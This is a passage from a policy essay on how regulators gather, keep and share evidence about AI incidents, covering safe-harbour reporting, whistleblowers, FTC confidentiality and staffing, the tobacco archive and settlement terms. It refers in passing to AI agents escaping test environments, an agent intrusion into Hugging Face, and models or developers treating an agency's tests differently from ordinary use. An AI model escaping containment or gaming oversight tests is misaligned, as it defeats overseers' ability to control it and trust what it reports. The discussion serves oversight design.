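The Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages pilots, controllers and others to report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, funds it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes warnings and a searchable database. The system has received more than two million reports.

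In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for a violation that the person reported within ten days. The violation must be inadvertent, and the person must not have committed another in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and record a violation, so reporting protects the person only from the penalty.

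The government gives up some punishment and the ability to trace most reports back to a pilot or airline. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common a problem is. They are better for discovering that a type of failure exists, such as a confusing runway sign that several crews have misread.

An AI version would need changes. A report about hundreds of agents entering another company's systems would identify the developer even without its name, because so few companies could have run the test. The Hugging Face intrusion would also probably not be covered if the system excluded events that harmed others. The system would be better suited to near misses, such as an agent finding a way out of its test environment but not using it. Individual engineers could report these even if their employer preferred to keep quiet, if the law protected them from the employer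 as well as the government.

A second model protects the analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send studies of medical errors to patient safety organizations. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those studies, but they can still get the patient's medical records. For AI, this would mean protecting a developer's report on why an agent escaped while letting investigators demand the logs. Investigators would lose some of the evidence of what the company knew, as well as the explanation, which may be the part they are least able to produce themselves.

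Evidence from environmental law suggests that leniency works best alongside enforcement. The EPA reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself. A safe harbour for AI could likewise collect many trivial incidents while developers kept quiet about the worst.

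### Protecting whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal information that a subpoena would not, such as that a company's lawyers stopped a study before it began. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report certain dangers to the authorities. The largest developers must also give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The law's definition of a protected employee leaves out many people who might notice a problem, including contractors and engineers whose main job is something else.

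Whistleblowers choose what to disclose, and may have seen only part of the company's work. Meta could therefore accuse its former researchers of leaking documents selectively, much as California accused OpenAI of describing only select incidents. To judge either complaint, an authority needs the power to obtain the remaining records.

Whistleblower protection also doesn't stop a company from limiting what each employee can see. Sattizahn testified that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta locked down internal discussion groups and kept sensitive findings from other teams. These restrictions made another leak less likely, but they also kept the findings from people who could have made the products safer.

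## Does the knowledge stay with the government after the case ends?

Confidentiality law can keep findings from government officials who could use them, much as Meta kept sensitive findings from employees who could have used them. An agency that has compelled a company to hand over files must usually keep them from the public and from most other agencies, and it may have to return some of them when the case closes.

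### What investigators may keep and share

The public cannot use a freedom of information request to get what a company gives the FTC in response to a compulsory demand. An FTC employee who makes this material public without authority can go to prison for up to a year. After the case, the company can ask for the return of anything that did not become evidence. The agency ordinarily keeps the copies it made, then decides under federal records rules which to discard.

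The FTC may show its files to another federal or state agency that promises to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Foreign enforcers can qualify under stricter conditions. California could therefore ask to see what OpenAI gave the FTC about the Hugging Face intrusion. A government laboratory that tests AI models but enforces no law probably could not see the files unless the company consented, even though the laboratory's engineers might understand them best.

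If the agency sues, a protective order usually adds further limits. The model order of the federal court in Northern California, which hears many technology cases, gives each side 60 days after a case ends to return or destroy the other's confidential material. Lawyers may keep an archive copy of filings, testimony and expert reports. Government lawyers often negotiate an exception for law enforcement. Without one, an agency could keep its expert's report on a model but lose the code and data behind it, so its staff could not later check or extend the analysis.

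Companies would fight demands much harder without such protections. Agencies do sometimes lose control of secrets, as the FTC did with its staff report on Google. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (February 2026) put safeguarding nonpublic information on a "watch list" of matters that need management's continued attention.

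### When the people leave

Some knowledge is never recorded in the case files. An engineer who spends a year on a company's systems learns which logs are unreliable and which documents the company's own staff ignore. Much of this knowledge leaves with hired experts like Michael Barr, who read Toyota's code, or outside reviewers like Guidehouse, which checked Meta's figures.

The FTC has begun to rely more on its own experts. Its competition bureau used them in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General, and case teams must now justify hiring outside experts. The agency made this change mainly to control costs. Most of these in-house experts are probably economists, but the agency could use its own engineers in the same way.

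Permanent staff leave too. About 250 people left the FTC in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly a fifth of its workforce and nearly double the usual number, so about a tenth leave in a normal year. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of a case team still at the agency after *t* years is 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>. Half the team would be gone in six to seven years, and 12 percent would remain after 20 years, the usual length of an FTC consent order. Engineers probably leave sooner, since AI companies can pay them far more.

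### Technologists in government

The FTC created its Office of Technology in February 2023 to support investigations and advise the rest of the agency. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that the agency planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its in-house technologists. That implies a total of about two dozen for an agency that investigates most of the US economy.

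The leadership of the FTC's Office of Technology has changed at least twice since the start of 2025. In February 2025, Jake Denton, a former Heritage Foundation researcher, replaced Stephanie Nguyen as chief technology officer, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025). Soon afterwards, the FTC dismissed about a dozen people across four offices, including the Office of Technology (Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025)). The FTC's more recent *Bureau Directors* list names Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* mentions the office but does not list its staff separately, so outsiders cannot tell how many technologists remain.

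The cuts have been uneven. Hughes (2025) reported in *FTC’s privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* that the privacy division lost only four of its 48 full-time employees between January and August 2025. The FTC says its total workforce fell from 1,292 in 2024 to 1,225 in 2025. When the agency began hiring again that September, it advertised for lawyers, paralegals and statisticians.

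The FTC also needs enough storage to keep the evidence. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC told Congress that its own servers were too small for its current investigations and asked for $3.2 million to expand its capacity to store and analyze large datasets. The agency's data was growing by 15 percent a year, enough to double in five years. A single demand for a frontier developer's agent logs could make it grow much faster. The FTC has since won a $14.6 million federal grant for a data analysis system.

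Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the chief of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which brought the Google and RealPage cases, said applicants no longer needed the substantial record the division had once required. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* quotes the division as admitting that its workload has stretched its staff and technology to the limit.

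State attorneys general do not appear to publish a combined count of their technologists. New York's office has a research department with its own data scientists, but many smaller offices depend on outside experts or on a larger state that leads a joint case.

The EU has more specialists. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in April 2023 to help enforce its rules for large online platforms, started with about 30 people. The AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, including lawyers, policy staff and administrators. Neither figure is a count of people who can test a frontier model.

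### The tobacco archive

Public documents avoid most of these problems, because anyone can read them without asking permission and new staff can learn from them what their predecessors knew. The best example comes from the lawsuits that US states brought against cigarette companies in the 1990s.

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the major tobacco companies in 1994 over the cost of treating smokers. Their lawyers spent years pursuing the companies' internal files and obtained about 35 million pages. The judge also applied the crime-fraud exception, which later came up in Meta's case, and ordered the companies to hand over some 39,000 documents they had withheld as privileged.

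Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in May 1998 for more than $6 billion and required them to pay for two public document depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in England, for ten years. That November, 46 other states signed a national settlement that required the companies to post documents online until 2010. It also created and funded an anti-smoking foundation. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the foundation's money to build a permanent archive in 2002, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

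*UCSF adds 151k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco Documents Library* (2024) reports that the tobacco archive held 17,893,389 documents in November 2024, including 2.9 million from the e-cigarette maker Juul. The Juul files have since grown to 4.9 million, according to *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*, so the archive now probably holds close to 20 million documents. The full library, which also covers opioids, chemicals and other industries, had more than 26 million by the end of 2025, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*.

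By the end of 2024, 1,209 publications had cited documents from the UCSF Industry Documents Library (*New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents*, 2025). Researchers used the tobacco files to show how companies controlled nicotine levels, studied teenage smokers and paid scientists to dispute the dangers of second-hand smoke. A news story used the newer Juul files to reveal two New York University professors' undisclosed ties to the company, after which several journals published clarifications (*UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents*, 2024).

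Governments also used the documents. In 2000, World Health Organization experts used them to describe how the industry had tried to undermine the organization's work. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on internal documents when she ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking. Congress cited that ruling in the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. The law came 11 years after the settlements, so the archive's main value was that it remained available.

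### Could an AI case produce an archive?

States would first need enough bargaining power to insist that a company's documents be made public. They still routinely demand this in some fields. Juul's settlements with several states required it, and Purdue Pharma's proposed $7.4 billion opioid settlement would make more than 30 million documents public. Large groups of states are already investigating OpenAI, so they could make the same demand.

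Many of the tobacco files were decades old and had lost their commercial value, which made them easier to publish. Juul's files were much newer, which suggests that files don't have to be old to be published. But Juul settled with North Carolina in 2021, and the library didn't begin work on the documents until December 2023 and was nearly finished only in January 2025. By then a frontier developer would have replaced its models several times.

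Removing personal information took much of that effort. The library released an average of 240,000 Juul documents a month. At that rate, releasing the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the newspapers' lawsuit would take almost seven years. Software could work faster, but the newspapers say heavy redaction made their copies unusable. Users also never agreed to have their private conversations published. A public archive of these logs would therefore be a bad idea, even if it were possible.

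The library also found that some files had lost most of their value because they came from large compressed folders whose structure had not been preserved. AI evidence is especially vulnerable to this because an agent's log refers to code, network records and model settings stored elsewhere, and is hard to interpret without them.

Cigarette companies could withhold trade secrets, and AI developers would want to withhold training methods and models. They would also have good reason to withhold logs that show how to break into a computer, at least until the owners of the affected software had fixed it. An AI archive could still include safety teams' emails, test reports, incident reviews and the arguments over whether to release a model. Like the tobacco files, these would be most useful for showing what the company knew. Engineers trying to find out why an agent escaped would still need the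 withheld material.

### Evidence that crosses borders

Documents can also reach a second government through a lawsuit. In *How Litigation Imports Foreign Regulation*, Zambrano (2021) found that US litigants often use discovery to obtain material that a company first gave to a foreign regulator. Foreign documents or enforcement have influenced dozens of the most important combined lawsuits in the US, which cover more than 100,000 claims.

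In one lawsuit, hundreds of women alleged that the anti-nausea drug Zofran had caused birth defects. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, pointed out that the FDA had repeatedly rejected such a link. But the women obtained animal studies that the company had submitted to Japan's health ministry in the 1990s. The studies suggested possible birth defects, and because of them the judge refused the company's request to end the case. The company eventually won because the FDA had rejected the warning the plaintiffs wanted, but the lawsuit had let a US court examine evidence that existed only because Japan had required it.

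Zambrano notes that multinational companies sometimes tell one regulator things they do not tell another. An AI developer would find this harder if one regulator could obtain the answers it gave to another. California, for example, could ask in discovery for everything OpenAI has told the European Commission about containment breaches, and compare it with the few dozen redacted documents the state says it received.

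The Commission might object to the disclosure of a developer's answers in a US lawsuit. Along with authorities in China, Japan and South Korea, it has opposed similar disclosure in US price-fixing cases, arguing that it would weaken enforcement at home. A developer that expects this disclosure will probably give the Commission shorter answers. The AI Office might then lose some of the candour it depends on, while California would gain evidence it could get in other ways.

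### Georgetown's case against consent decrees

A settlement can also fail because it requires the wrong things. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, a Georgetown University paper published in July 2026 by Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, argues that consent decrees usually produce compliance systems and leave the harmful product much as it was. A typical FTC privacy order makes the company set up a "comprehensive" program, appoint staff to run it and pay for audits. A company that breaks the law again usually pays a fairly small fine and signs a similar order.

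They base this judgment on experience and do not measure how many orders changed a product. They acknowledge some exceptions, and Meta's housing settlement is another, since it changed who saw the ads. But the criticism fits the Volkswagen monitor well, since he examined the company's compliance program and not its engines.

The paper proposes several new records, including "diff maps" that companies would have to keep, named after a program that lists the differences between two versions of a file. A diff map would show how a management instruction became code, including who interpreted it and how they understood vague words such as "consent". The company would update the map whenever its operations changed, and an inaccurate map would itself be a violation.

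A diff map would work better for Kurbo's sign-up screen than for a frontier model. To keep a model inside a test environment, a developer trains it with examples and rewards and then tests whether it stays there, because the developer cannot write that rule into the model as a line of code. A diff map could record the examples, rewards and tests, which would help an investigator a great deal. But Cohen and colleagues also want it to trace unexpected behaviour to its cause, which developers often cannot do.

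When an investigation leads to charges, the agency would have to write an "accountability autopsy", even if the company settled. The report would identify everyone responsible for the violation and, where a safeguard failed, could include a technical study of how it failed. Trial lawyers tend to stop investigating once they can win, and this requirement would counter that. Settlements would take longer, which the paper presents as an advantage because it discourages quick deals. The report would also name individuals, and engineers who expect to be named may write less down.

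Under the paper's proposal, an agency that dropped a major investigation would sometimes have to publish a "declination report" explaining why. This could help in cases like the FTC's first Google investigation, where the public learned only by accident what the agency had heard about clicks. The reports would be limited mostly to investigations that the public already knows about or that produced extensive evidence, because news of an investigation can hurt even a company that is cleared.

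Another proposal would have investigators prepare a "common file" for any federal or state agency with power to enforce the law in the same matter, unless there was a compelling reason to refuse. A testing laboratory that enforces no law would not qualify. A further proposal would create a Digital Redesign Bureau, which would employ designers and other specialists to help agencies draft subpoenas and judge a company's proposed changes. It would have no enforcement power of its own. The bureau might preserve more knowledge than the file, because the same people could work on one agency's case this year and another's the next, but Congress would have to create and fund it.

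### Terms a settlement could include

An agency can ask for better terms without waiting for Congress, though the company will want something in return for each one.

The least burdensome option is permission to share the technical evidence. The company could agree to let named bodies, such as a government testing laboratory, other states and the EU's AI Office, see the evidence and use it for research. Each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. The company will also worry that another agency will use the evidence to sue it. The settlement could forbid recipients from using the evidence to seek penalties, but that would weaken deterrence somewhat.

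The two sides could also publish agreed technical findings. Volkswagen's plea included an agreed statement of facts, but it gave little detail on the software. A more useful statement would explain the system's design, the failure, the tests that missed it and the repair. Companies resist such statements because people who sue later can quote them. They might accept one that describes what happened without admitting fault, perhaps in exchange for a smaller penalty. Working attack methods could go in a confidential annex.

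Old model versions are cheap to store. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running it years later costs more, because the developer must also keep compatible software and hardware. Theft is a bigger concern than cost, so the developer should keep the copy and give the agency its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Even a tiny change would produce a different code, so an investigator could confirm years later that the model was the original. If the developer had trained the model on unlawfully obtained data, the settlement would have to forbid any commercial use of it.

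Continuing test access would let the agency repeat the same tests on each release and on the most capable internal models to see whether a repair still worked. The developer might recognize the agency's account and treat it differently, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, so the agency should also test released models through ordinary customer accounts. The agency would have to pay for computing and for people to read the results. Its right to test would also end with the settlement, as the Justice Department's access to Meta's measurements did in June 2026.

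All of these terms need staff who can use them. Ten engineers at $300,000 a year, including benefits, would cost $3 million a year, a small sum for a frontier developer. But US federal agencies generally must send money they receive to the Treasury and cannot spend it without Congress's approval, so the FTC could not simply have a company pay its engineers. A company can more easily pay for an outside monitor or technical committee, which helps explain why so much expertise ends up outside the government. Some states let their attorneys general keep settlement money for future enforcement. They could use it to hire engineers, but would need other funding once it ran out.
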